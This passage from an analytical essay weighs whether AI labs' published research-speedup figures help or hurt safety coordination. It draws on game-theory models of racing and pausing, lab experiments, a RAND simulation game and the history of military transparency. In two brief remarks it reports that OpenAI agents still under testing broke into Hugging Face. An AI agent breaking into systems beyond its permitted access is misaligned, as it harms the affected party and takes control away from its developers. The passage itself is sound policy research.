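In both models, each side chooses its safety level once, so it can't punish a rival that speeds up or reward one that slows down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, call Armstrong's model static for this reason and let firms adjust their speed over time. Without repeated play, a model can capture how information provokes a rival but not how it helps rivals keep a promise, so both models are biased against openness.

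Repeating the game could also raise the risk. Another commenter on the forum post suggests a game of hundreds of rounds, in which each side earns money and power in proportion to what it has invested in capabilities. A company would then have a reason to hurry in every round, even without a final prize.

Capabilities are also fixed in both models. A company that learns it is close behind can cut its safety level, but it can't raise money or buy more chips. Much of the worry about publishing speedups is that investors and governments will add resources, which these models leave out. They also assume that both sides are equally well informed, which isn't true when one company publishes and its rivals don't.

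Finally, the models are about levels of progress, while a speedup is a rate. To work out the gap, a rival needs to know the leader's current level, and a speedup figure is at best a clue to the leader's future progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying heavily on any one model, including their own.

### What a follower can learn from a published speedup

Suppose a follower is half a year behind when the leader announces that its research now goes 1.75 times as fast, the rate a Redwood Research author calculated for a fourfold increase in staff productivity. If the follower's pace doesn't change, a year later it will be behind by 1.25 years of work at the old pace, and it may decide that it can't catch up.

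But the follower may have similar tools and speed up just as much. It is then still behind by what used to be half a year of work, but that work now takes only about three and a half months, so the follower is closer in time than before. If it also thinks the leader's methods are easy to copy, the announcement may encourage it to try.

So one follower can conclude from a figure that the race is close while another concludes from the same figure that it is distant, depending on what each knows about its own speedup. The leader usually can't tell which followers will see a close race. With several companies near the frontier, at least one is likely to be close, and in Armstrong's model the nearest rival determines the leader's safety.

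A speedup figure can also change how decisive people think the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states treat a race as more decisive when they expect progress to be fast and certain. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the American government greatly increased its funding. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress may raise the risk needlessly.

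A company could reduce that danger by stating the limits of its figure when it publishes it, as Anthropic did with its eightfold code figure. Rivals would then have less reason to conclude that small leads will soon become unbeatable.

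## Models in which seeing a rival's progress makes a joint slowdown possible

A conditional slowdown, in which each company slows down only if its rivals do, requires companies to see each other's progress. Otherwise a company can agree to slow down and then carry on at full speed without consequence. Companies can foresee this, so none has a reason to slow down. Some newer models, unlike the static ones of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, let companies react to what they see.

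Game theorists call a set of plans, one for each player, an equilibrium if no player would gain by changing only its own plan. It may be an equilibrium for both companies to race whatever happens. It may also be an equilibrium for each to go slowly as long as the other does, and to race for good once the other speeds up. The slow equilibrium depends on the threat of that race. A company that speeds up first gains until its rival notices and loses afterwards, so the threat works only if the rival would notice soon enough and the race would be bad enough.

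Asked at Davos whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis said, "I think so." In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this answer and study why firms that would all like to stop might still fail to.

### When a stop is permanent and everyone sees it

Their model has two firms that develop technology at the same fixed speed until they stop, after which they cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is pushing the frontier forward, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

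Early on, the gain from better technology outweighs the risk, so each firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. Later the firms reach a ceiling, the point where neither would want to go on alone if its rival stopped at the same level. The ceiling comes when the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens, catches up with the rate at which further development raises the firm's profit.

If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither pushes the technology past the ceiling in any equilibrium. A firm loses nothing by stopping first at the ceiling, because it knows its rival will see this and do better by stopping too than by continuing alone.

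Even when firms can see each other's progress perfectly, they stop later than would be best for both. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25, and the hazard grows over time. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, the firms stop when the hazard reaches 0.5. A binding contract would have them stop at 0.25, which is best for them jointly because each firm's progress lowers its rival's profit by half as much as it raises its own.

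### When the news travels slowly

Fudenberg and Koh then let the news of a stop arrive after a random delay. Until it arrives, the stopped firm's technology stands still while its rival's improves, and the danger persists because of the rival's progress.

They work through a case with a discount rate of 0.1 and a constant hazard of 1, which means that a race ends in disaster after one unit of time on average. Measured against current profit, the choices are worth the following to a firm:

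- both stop now: 10;
- both race until disaster: 1.18;
- it stops and its rival never finds out: 0.74.

With these numbers, stopping first beats racing forever as long as the average delay is under 15 units. At 15 units, the news has only a one in 16 chance of arriving before the disaster, but a safe outcome is worth so much more than a race that stopping first and racing have about the same expected payoff. If the delay is longer, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes, although equilibria in which they stop remain.

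When news travels faster than that, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example. But the firm that stops second ends up with the better technology, so each may continue past the ceiling, hoping the other will stop first. They tend not to hold out for long if detection is fast, because the firm that stops second gains only what it can earn before the news reaches it, while both lose from the continuing danger. Fudenberg and Koh show that the average overshoot shrinks at least roughly in proportion to the delay in detection.

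### When a firm doubts that its rival would ever stop

So far, each firm has known that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that either firm may instead be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. They define trust as the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational, so it has nothing to do with honesty. A company whose leaders didn't believe in the danger would behave like the type that never stops.

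Two rational firms can now stop together on a date that both expect, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. The table shows how much trust each option requires, using the same numbers as before.

| Average delay before a stop becomes known | Trust below which both firms always race | Trust above which a firm gains by stopping first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
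| 0.5 | 7.9% | 7.9% |

When trust is between the two thresholds, stopping together and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Above the higher threshold, the probability that two rational firms race forever has an upper limit, which falls quickly as trust rises.

As visibility improves, two firms whose trust in each other is 8.3% lose one kind of slowdown and then gain another. With an average delay of 4, they can stop together, but with a delay of 2 or 1 they always race. With a delay of 0.5, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

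The reason is that each firm can wait to stop until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. When news is slow, disaster may well come before the confirmation, so the firm does better to stop on the expected date. Faster news makes waiting less risky, so both firms prefer to wait and neither stops. News must travel very fast before a firm can stop first and count on a rational rival to follow before much harm is done.

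In the example, this double-edged effect applies only to firms whose trust lies between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster news never rules out a slowdown before it has made stopping first worthwhile. The thresholds are low because a safe outcome is worth more than eight times as much as a race, and a milder danger would raise them. The protection is also weak just above a threshold. At 8.3% trust and a delay of 0.5, the upper limit on the probability that two rational firms race forever is about 90%, compared with under 1% at 50% trust.

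In issue 468 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark of Anthropic concluded that a slowdown requires companies to share information about their AI development and requires tools to verify it, and he saw parallels with nuclear arms control. He quoted the double-edged result but didn't discuss what it means for a partial improvement in transparency, which could do harm if firms are in the narrow band.

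In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn that a rival has stopped, which they couldn't learn from a speedup figure. A company could report a large speedup while holding its models back, or say nothing for reasons of its own. Silence is ambiguous in the model too, since it may mean that the rival is still racing or that it has stopped but the news hasn't arrived.

### When firms can slow down and speed up again

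Permanent stops are a strong assumption, and AI companies have offered to slow down rather than stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose any speed between 0 and 1 and change it at any time. They add a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, which rises at a constant speed g below 1. There is a hazard only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold. Pacing means that both firms advance along the threshold at speed g.

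Profits work much as before. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Take α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate r of 3 and g = 0.5, with a constant hazard h above the threshold. These numbers are illustrative. They lead to three cases:

- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), here 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing isn't.
- If h is between 0.5 and (1 − g)α, here 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
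- If h is above 1, pacing is an equilibrium. A plan to race in every situation isn't, because a firm that is ahead would gain by slowing down for a while.

Seeing a rival's progress doesn't make a joint slowdown possible when the hazard is low. For two firms level with each other on the threshold, pacing for ever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), which is 0.4, and racing for ever is worth 1/(2 + h), which is 0.417 at h = 0.4. A firm can secure at least 0.417 by racing, whatever its rival does. It therefore has no reason to accept 0.4, even if each firm could watch every experiment the other ran. Harsher punishment doesn't help either, as Fudenberg and Koh find the same cutoff when both firms threaten to race for ever after any breach.

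Faster safety research makes pacing possible at lower hazards. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3, so firms facing a hazard of 0.4 can now pace. They give up less by pacing when the safe speed is closer to full speed.

In the middle case, the outcome depends on what a firm expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader that is at the threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. If the leader slows down and the follower does the same after catching up, both are safe from then on. If the follower would race regardless, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 from slowing down and 0.3448 from racing at once. The leader's technology and the danger it faces are the same in both situations. Seeing each other's progress therefore makes a joint slowdown possible here but doesn't guarantee it.

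### How long progress can stay hidden

Fudenberg and Koh then add a monitoring lag of fixed length L to the model. A firm that breaks its promise can race for L units of time while its rival, unaware, keeps pacing. The rival then finds out and races too, but the firm that cheated keeps a lead of (1 − g)L.

With the numbers above, the value of cheating can be worked out in three steps.

1. While the rival is still pacing, the cheat's profits shrink in present value at a rate of 1.5 + h. The 1.5 is the discount rate of 3, minus 2 for the cheat's own progress, plus 0.5 for the rival's.
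2. After discovery the rival moves at full speed, so the rate becomes 2 + h.
3. Adding up the profits from both periods gives B(L) = 1/(1.5 + h) − 0.5e^(−(1.5 + h)L) / [(1.5 + h)(2 + h)].

Pacing survives if B(L) is no more than 0.4, the value of pacing. Setting the two equal and solving for L gives the longest lag that the arrangement can bear:

L* = −ln[0.8(1 − h)(2 + h)] / (1.5 + h).

| Hazard h | Longest lag at which pacing survives | Cheat's extra profit after discovery at that lag |
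|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none | – |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 4.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 36% |
| 1 or more | any | – |

The last column compares the cheating firm's profits with what it would earn if both firms had started racing together. The greater the danger, the larger the head start a firm will give up to avoid a race. When the hazard is 1 or more, a firm wouldn't want to leave the threshold even if its rival never responded.

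The model's unit of time has no fixed length in months or years. If the firms discounted future profits at 30% a year, a discount rate of 3 per unit would make each unit ten years long, and the three lags would be about 11, 32 and 73 months. At 60% a year, the lags would be half as long. In the model, a longer lag makes pacing harder to sustain, but the model can't be used to determine whether the lag in today's AI industry is too long.

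Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, including very short ones. If a rival will race no matter what, a firm that slows down from a level start loses profit without making anyone safer, because the rival is still pushing the frontier. For high hazards, this result rests on a weaker test than the three cases above, which shows only that a firm wouldn't want a different plan at the outset, not that it would stick to the plan after every possible turn of events.

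Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance through an embedded evaluator. A published speedup figure is a less precise signal of that progress because it doesn't show how far the internal models have advanced.

### How faster research shortens the time available

The speedup itself also matters, whether or not anyone publishes it. In this model it raises the top speed, so a hidden race yields a bigger lead in the same time and rivals have to notice it sooner. If the top speed rises by a fifth, to 1.2, while safety research still advances at 0.5 and the hazard is 0.75, the lag falls from 0.27 to 0.03. It falls only to 0.12 if safety research also speeds up by a fifth, or to 0.13 if the hazard rises by a fifth instead.

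In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan finds a similar problem in a model of two countries that agree to pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes can advance faster the longer the pause has lasted. In his example, the follower starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch the halted leader if it resumed at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it resumed after two years. The leader has to detect the breach and respond within that time.

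Monitoring can deter cheating on a pause without catching every breach. In Gan's example, honouring the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an undetected breach is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats, and an open race is worth 1.0. If a breach has a 32% chance of being discovered in time, its expected value is about 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or 2.5. Cheating is then no better than honouring the pause, even though about two in three breaches would succeed.

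As the time to respond shrinks, the countries have to spend more on monitoring to keep the same deterrent. After month 18.9, monitoring costs more than they gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. Mutual racing is an equilibrium here too.

These dates depend heavily on assumptions. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. He also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In his calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced stage first. If only reaching that stage first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, then checked it himself.

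### Why these models disagree with the static ones

In Armstrong's model, a leader that learns a rival is close cuts its precautions, and the game ends there. Roussel and colleagues also use a one-shot model, but they list that as a limitation and think a sequence of moves would be more realistic. Once firms can move repeatedly, they can use what they know about a rival's progress to reward restraint and punish a breach.

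The two groups of models also differ in what the firms find out. Armstrong's teams learn how able their rivals are, which no one can change, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals have done. Each of Fudenberg and Koh's firms knows where its rival stands at the start, so neither can be frightened by discovering that the other is close. Firms in these models also don't choose their safety spending, because the safety threshold rises by itself. Fudenberg and Koh therefore leave out the danger Armstrong describes, and their results don't show that it is absent when firms can respond to each other. Armstrong's model, in turn, leaves out the benefit that Fudenberg and Koh find. A published speedup could frighten a close rival at first and still help the two keep an agreement later.

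Whether firms can sustain a joint slowdown depends largely on whether the race ends. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits indefinitely and a lead is worth only somewhat more than a tie, so rivals can always punish a cheat later. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. There, verification of research slows the race during development but destabilizes the endgame, when a competitor could break out. This is consistent with the role of punishment, since a firm that expects to win before anyone can respond need not fear retaliation. If a company thought recursive self-improvement would bring it a lasting victory, the threat that sustains pacing would be weakest when restraint mattered most.

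### What happens with more firms, wider harm and disputed risk

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have two firms, but the AI frontier has more. They note that the result about the ceiling extends to any number of firms if everyone sees every stop at once. Each firm that stops knows the others will see it, and the last one left then prefers to stop too. They give no such result for slow news or weak trust, where the number of firms matters a good deal. At an average delay of 2, a firm in the earlier example needs 17% trust in its rival to stop first. With four rivals, all of them must be rational, because one holdout is enough to keep the danger going. If the firm trusts each at 60%, independently, the chance that all four are rational is only 13%.

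They also suspect that more visibility could backfire if the risk depends on how many firms are near the frontier. A firm that stopped would then make the race safer for the others, which might race for longer.

In both papers, firms lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to society, so their results are pessimistic on this point. But they also assume that every disaster puts both firms out of business, which many serious accidents would not do. OpenAI, for example, kept operating after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In the model, a company that expects to survive the likely accidents faces a lower hazard than the public does, and if that hazard is below the lower cutoff, no amount of visibility will make the company slow down.

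The lag result also assumes that internal models earn nothing and endanger no one until they are released. That isn't true of AI, since the break-in at Hugging Face came from agents that were still being tested. Cheating would be less attractive if hidden models were dangerous, and more attractive if they sped up further research.

The risk may also restrain firms less if it persists after they stop. Fudenberg and Koh sketch a version of *Racing to Ruin* in which the background risk depends on the most advanced technology built so far. In that version, only the rate at which the risk grows holds firms back. A high risk that is no longer rising gives them no reason to stop, because they bear it whether or not they stop.

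Finally, the firms in these models know the risk and agree about it, but AI developers don't. Suppose one firm puts the hazard at 0.75 and its rival puts it at 0.4. The first would pace if the other did, but the rival prefers racing to any outcome it could get by pacing, so seeing the first firm slow down wouldn't change its mind.

Publishing a speedup could make pacing easier or harder by changing such beliefs. If it persuades the rival that AI is advancing too fast to control, the rival's estimate of the hazard may rise above the 0.5 cutoff, and pacing becomes possible. If it persuades both firms that the gains from progress are larger than they thought, the cutoff itself rises. For example, raising α from 2 to 2.3 lifts the cutoff to 0.65, so two firms that agree on a hazard of 0.6 could have paced before but no longer can.

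## Experiments and simulation games on rivals who can see each other

The formal models make assumptions about how people respond to what they learn about a rival. In Armstrong's model, teams cut corners when the race is close, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can respond when a rival speeds up. Experimenters have put people in comparable situations with small sums of money at stake, and policy researchers have run simulation games in which participants play officials or AI companies. Only some of this work is about AI, and little of it compares rivals who can see each other with rivals who can't.

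### A race between two strangers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, paired them at random, and asked each to act as a company racing for technological supremacy. The main analysis covers 338 players and 2,888 choices.

In each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Each player got 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

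Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance.

| Maximum risk | Players analysed | Share of Unsafe choices | Expected units for each player if both always choose Unsafe |
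|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 7 |

The last column follows from the rules for a nine-round race. Two players who always chose Safe would get 59 each. At the higher risks, two players who both chose Unsafe would get far less, yet people still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

The researchers pre-registered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected players to be safer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and a player's taste for gambling to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction.

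The researchers added the 10% group later, after players' behaviour had departed from their original model. This group was more reckless, but the low risk may not be the reason. The researchers ran the groups at different times, and 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in recklessness was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

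### What players did after seeing a rival's move

The experiment's central findings are exploratory. The researchers looked for them after the pre-registered predictions had failed, which makes it more likely that some are coincidences.

After each round, players saw the other's choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, but they reacted mostly to the choice. When the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. A player's own first move mattered less. Players who opened with Unsafe had about 1.3 times the odds of choosing it later. That ratio fell to about 1.2, no longer clearly distinguishable from chance, once the analysis included recent moves and race position.

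The evidence on position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect is barely significant (p = 0.048) and is not significant in an analysis that excludes first-round choices. In the same estimates, when a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, each step of lead raised the odds by nearly a fifth. A simpler analysis that averages over these situations found leaders, if anything, slightly more reckless than followers.

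The response to the opponent also shrinks in the pre-registered version of the regression, to odds about 1.3 times as high (p = 0.057). That version gives each pair its own baseline rate of recklessness, which may include some of what partners had picked up from each other. The researchers warn against interpreting any of these numbers as causal.

The rules also gave players who were behind a reason other than fear to be reckless. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could choose Unsafe in every remaining round, earn more each time and risk nothing. But an AI company's accidents can hurt it whether or not it wins.

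The payoffs made it important that players could see each other. Suppose a rival always plays Safe in a nine-round race. A player who chooses Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, because any lead wins, as in Armstrong's model. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, that single choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so it is worth about 99 units in expectation, compared with 59 for staying Safe. But if the rival sees the Unsafe choice and copies it in the next round, the lead is gone unless the race has already ended.

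The researchers simulated players who followed one of four simple strategies. Two ignored the rival, and two copied its last move but differed in their opening move. When the maximum risk was 90%, the only equilibrium among the four was to open with Safe and then copy the rival. A player can't follow that strategy without seeing the rival's moves, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's argument that visibility makes restraint possible. The simulations matched real behaviour best when the simulated players only loosely favoured strategies with higher payoffs, so they are a weak guide to people's reasoning.

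The experiment shows that people respond in kind to visible recklessness and caution. But every pair could see everything, so it can't show whether people would have been safer if they couldn't see each other.

### Contests with and without feedback

Economists have tested the effects of feedback in contests where people spend money to win a prize. This spending corresponds to an AI company adding chips and researchers, not skipping precautions.

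*Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games* (Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton, 2013) compares two ways of awarding a prize. In a share contest, each person receives a share of the prize in proportion to their spending. In a lottery contest, one person gets the whole prize, and spending determines the chance of winning. In theory, people who care only about their average earnings should spend the same in both, for example £2.50 each when two people compete for £10.

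In the share contest, people who saw only their own earnings settled at about the level of spending that theory predicts. When they could also see their rivals' choices and earnings, they spent more.

In the lottery contest, feedback had a stronger effect in the opposite direction. People who saw only their own results together usually spent more than the prize was worth. Fallucchi and colleagues found that seeing rivals' choices and earnings significantly reduced this spending.

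Arithmetic may explain the difference. Suppose two people split £10 in proportion to what they spend, and one spends £3 while the other spends £2. The first receives £6, a profit of £3, and the second receives £4, a profit of £2. Anyone who sees both results has a reason to copy the bigger spender, although each would have made £4 if both had spent £1. In a lottery, the bigger spender may well win nothing, and seeing that could discourage others from spending as much.

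AI companies currently divide a market, which resembles the share contest. If they came to believe that one firm would win everything, their situation would be closer to the lottery. On this evidence, publicity would increase spending in today's market and reduce it in the winner-take-all race many people fear. Armstrong finds openness dangerous when the winner takes all, but in that model the smallest lead decides the race, whereas in a lottery a little more spending only slightly improves the odds. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find openness safer than secrecy when small leads matter little. Their result agrees only partly with the lottery evidence, because the rivals in their model learn each other's ability and choose how much safety to give up.

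In the lottery contest, feedback about rivals had reduced overspending when people had to disclose what they spent. Fallucchi and colleagues then let people choose whether to spend publicly or privately. People spent mostly in private, and overspending returned to roughly the level seen when nobody had information about rivals.

This is a warning about voluntary disclosure, although the contestants had no investors to attract or voters to persuade, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had both when they chose to publish in 2026.

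In a separate experiment, Mago, Samak and Sheremeta (2016), in *Facing Your Opponents*, found that feedback on others' effort left total effort unchanged but made people's efforts more alike, so some people must have increased their effort and others reduced it. Average effort was higher than theory predicts, with or without feedback.

The results may differ because Fallucchi's players also saw what their rivals earned, and so could learn that heavy spending was wasteful. A published speedup doesn't show whether it was worth the spending, so it is more like the information Mago's players had.

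### Whether people give up when they fall behind

In Armstrong's model, a follower far behind lets the leader win. Patent races, in which players invest in research until one reaches a target, partly test this prediction.

Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002) tested a theory by Harris and Vickers, in which the gap between competitors shapes how much each invests. The players mostly didn't behave as predicted. Leaders invested no more than followers who were moderately behind, and the race didn't turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players invested more as they neared the end, but players in general did too, so the tie itself may not have been the reason.

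*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* describes a later experiment in which anonymous pairs had complete information about the race. Tied players exerted the most effort, followed by leaders and then followers. This fits the prediction that disclosure is most dangerous when it reveals a close race. Followers eased off in this experiment but not in Zizzo's, so counting on a follower to give up is risky.

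Players also invested more after a round in which they had benefited from spillovers, the research gains that pass from one competitor to another. Publishing only a speedup figure shares no methods, so it wouldn't have this effect. If a company also explained how it got the speedup, its followers might invest more, even though it had hoped to discourage them.

In a patent race, effort costs money, so a player who is behind can save some by giving up. In the 2026 AI experiment, by contrast, the faster option, Unsafe, paid more in every round. An AI company faces both situations, since extra chips are expensive while shorter safety tests save time and staff. A follower that decides it can't win might therefore buy fewer chips but still cut its testing, to get products out while they are worth something.

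### Adding a chance of being caught

In the 2026 experiment, players could see each other, but there was no other monitoring and nobody could impose a penalty. The researchers recommend testing transparency, commitments, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns in future versions.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) gives a mathematical model of what such a version might look like. In each round, a developer that ignores precautions may be found out. If it is, customers refuse its product as unsafe and it earns nothing that round.

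With the payoffs from the 2026 experiment, this rule would work only if offenders were caught often. Against a Safe rival, an Unsafe choice earns 2.4 units and a Safe one earns 1. If a player who is caught loses only that round's earnings, Safe earns more on average only if the chance of being caught exceeds about 58%. The prize for finishing first would raise the required chance, and the risk of a setback would lower it.

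In Gan's example of a pause between two countries, a 32% chance of timely discovery was enough to deter cheating. Discovery ended the whole agreement, so a country that cheated stood to lose much more than one round's income. How much monitoring a slowdown needs therefore depends on what happens after a breach is discovered.

### When officials learn of a rival's plan

In simulation games, players can respond in ways that a two-button experiment doesn't allow, such as negotiating or changing the law. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise by RAND, an American research institution. Participants advised the US president, with a simulated national security adviser leading the discussion.

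Participants first received intelligence that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company had crossed a performance threshold it claimed was AGI, and that it wanted government support.

Participants who already worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants who believed that the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

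When participants discussed what was slowing AI companies down, they often proposed more investment and looser energy rules. They also considered giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. If an official reacted to a real speedup figure this way, the response would help both the company that published it and its domestic competitors.

Participants also struggled to judge whether China's 12-month timetable and the American company's announcement were true, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. An audited figure would have helped them assess the company's announcement but not China's timetable.

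All six runs used the same scenario, so there was no comparison group of officials who hadn't heard the news. The exercise therefore can't show how much of the participants' desire to accelerate came from the news and how much they already had. The news was also far more dramatic than a report that engineers are merging more code.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes another such exercise, a simulation game about AI races called Intelligence Rising. Participants play states, including the United States and China, and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. The game includes more of the real actors than the RAND exercise or the two-player experiment. But the designers of any such game decide which rivals exist and what moves they can make, so a race that develops may partly reflect those choices.

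### How far small games apply to firms and states

Players in the two-player experiment could win a few pounds for about 20 minutes' work. People may gamble more freely with a £2 prize than a board would with its company, so the share of Unsafe choices is weak evidence of how often a real developer would cut corners on safety. The tendency to match a rival's move is more likely to carry over to real developers, since it also appears in many experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

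Anonymity may also affect how hard people compete. Mago and colleagues found that people spent less when they could see photographs of their opponents. Heads of AI companies know one another and sometimes share a stage, so experiments with strangers could exaggerate how hard these executives would compete. This may not apply to two governments that regard each other as adversaries.

In the 2026 experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. In the formal models, a disaster hurts everyone, so each side has reason to want the other to be careful and to fear its haste. An experiment with private losses can't measure the effect of either motive.

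Players could also see exactly what their rival had done in the previous round. A company that reads a rival's speedup figure doesn't learn whether the rival shortened its safety tests, so even if the rival has been careful, the company sees little evidence of caution that it could copy.

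## The record of military transparency between rival states

States have watched each other's armaments for more than a century, with far more at stake than the £2 that players competed for in the AI race experiment. Historians can often establish afterwards whether a government was right about its rival. No case has a control group, but each shows how a government reacted to evidence of how fast its rival was arming.

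### How one state's safety threatens another

States can end up in an arms race even if none of them wants more than it already has. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) attributes this to the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German trade and colonies. Germany's new fleet threatened Britain more directly. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin.

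Governments that don't notice the security dilemma make it worse. A government that knows its own weapons are defensive tends to assume that its rival knows this too, so it takes the rival's objections as proof of bad intentions. Jervis also cites a 1903 British army memorandum in favour of building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compares what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but leaves out the possibility that neither would.

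Jervis thought inspection could help when each side is willing to cooperate as long as the other does. It relieves immediate worries and gives warning of later dangers, although even perfect inspection can't show what a government will want in ten years. Some scholars are more optimistic, such as Stephen Van Evera, who claims that "anything that makes the world more transparent will reduce the risk of war" (quoted in IGCC, 2011).

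But accurate information about a rival calms a state only if the state had feared something worse. If a state thinks its rival is equally likely to be building four ships or eight, learning that the number is four would calm it, but learning that the number is eight would not.

- If it plans for the average, it builds against six. The truth then makes it cut two ships or add two, and the effects cancel out on average.
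- If it plans for the worst, it already builds against eight, so the truth can only slow it down.
- If it plans for the average but finds ships easier to order than to cancel, it might add two after bad news and cut only one after good news. Openness would then increase building on average.

### Openness in a crisis

Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord tested the optimistic view of transparency in *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999). They studied seven crises, from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969, in which neither side wanted war. Four still ended in war. According to Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, they found that openness often made matters worse. Its effect was unclear in the case of the First World War, and in one crisis secrecy seemed to let tensions ease.

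In 1967 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could follow Israeli politics through an open press. Reporters emphasised Israeli leaders' most belligerent statements and public disagreement over how to respond. Nasser concluded that he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain, and a war followed that neither side had wanted. Finel and Lord think he had so much material that he could find support for whatever he already believed.

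Finel and Lord found the same problem between two democracies. When Britain and France quarrelled over the Upper Nile in 1898, newspapers in both countries emphasized threats and downplayed conciliatory remarks. The two governments kept talking in secret, and France backed down. Finel and Lord suggest that without the publicity, the crisis might have ended sooner or never begun.

Seven crises are a small sample, and journalists pay most attention to quarrels that are already dangerous, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from openness. In an arms race, officials also have years to separate accurate information from inaccurate. But Goldstein's version of Anthropic's June essay showed that information can be distorted without a crisis. Lord herself wrote that transparency is good for international politics on balance, though unlikely to be an easy route to peace.

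Noise can also arise inside a government. Casler and Jost, in *Lost in Transmission*, studied India's dealings with China in 1962 and with Pakistan in 1965, before and after India reformed its institutions. They argue that bureaucracies distort a leader's message more when leaders and officials share little information with each other. A government's signals can therefore be clear or muddled whether or not it is open to the press.

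Finel and Lord studied information that spread without anyone managing it. Lindley (2006), in *Promoting Peace with Information*, asked when institutions that deliberately provide information reduce the risk of war, using cases from the great-power conferences after 1815 to United Nations peacekeeping. He found such institutions most useful where the parties knew little about each other and the institution had better information, and less useful where adversaries already had good intelligence. They may also be less useful to AI companies that already learn about each other by hiring each other's staff.

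### The naval scare of 1909

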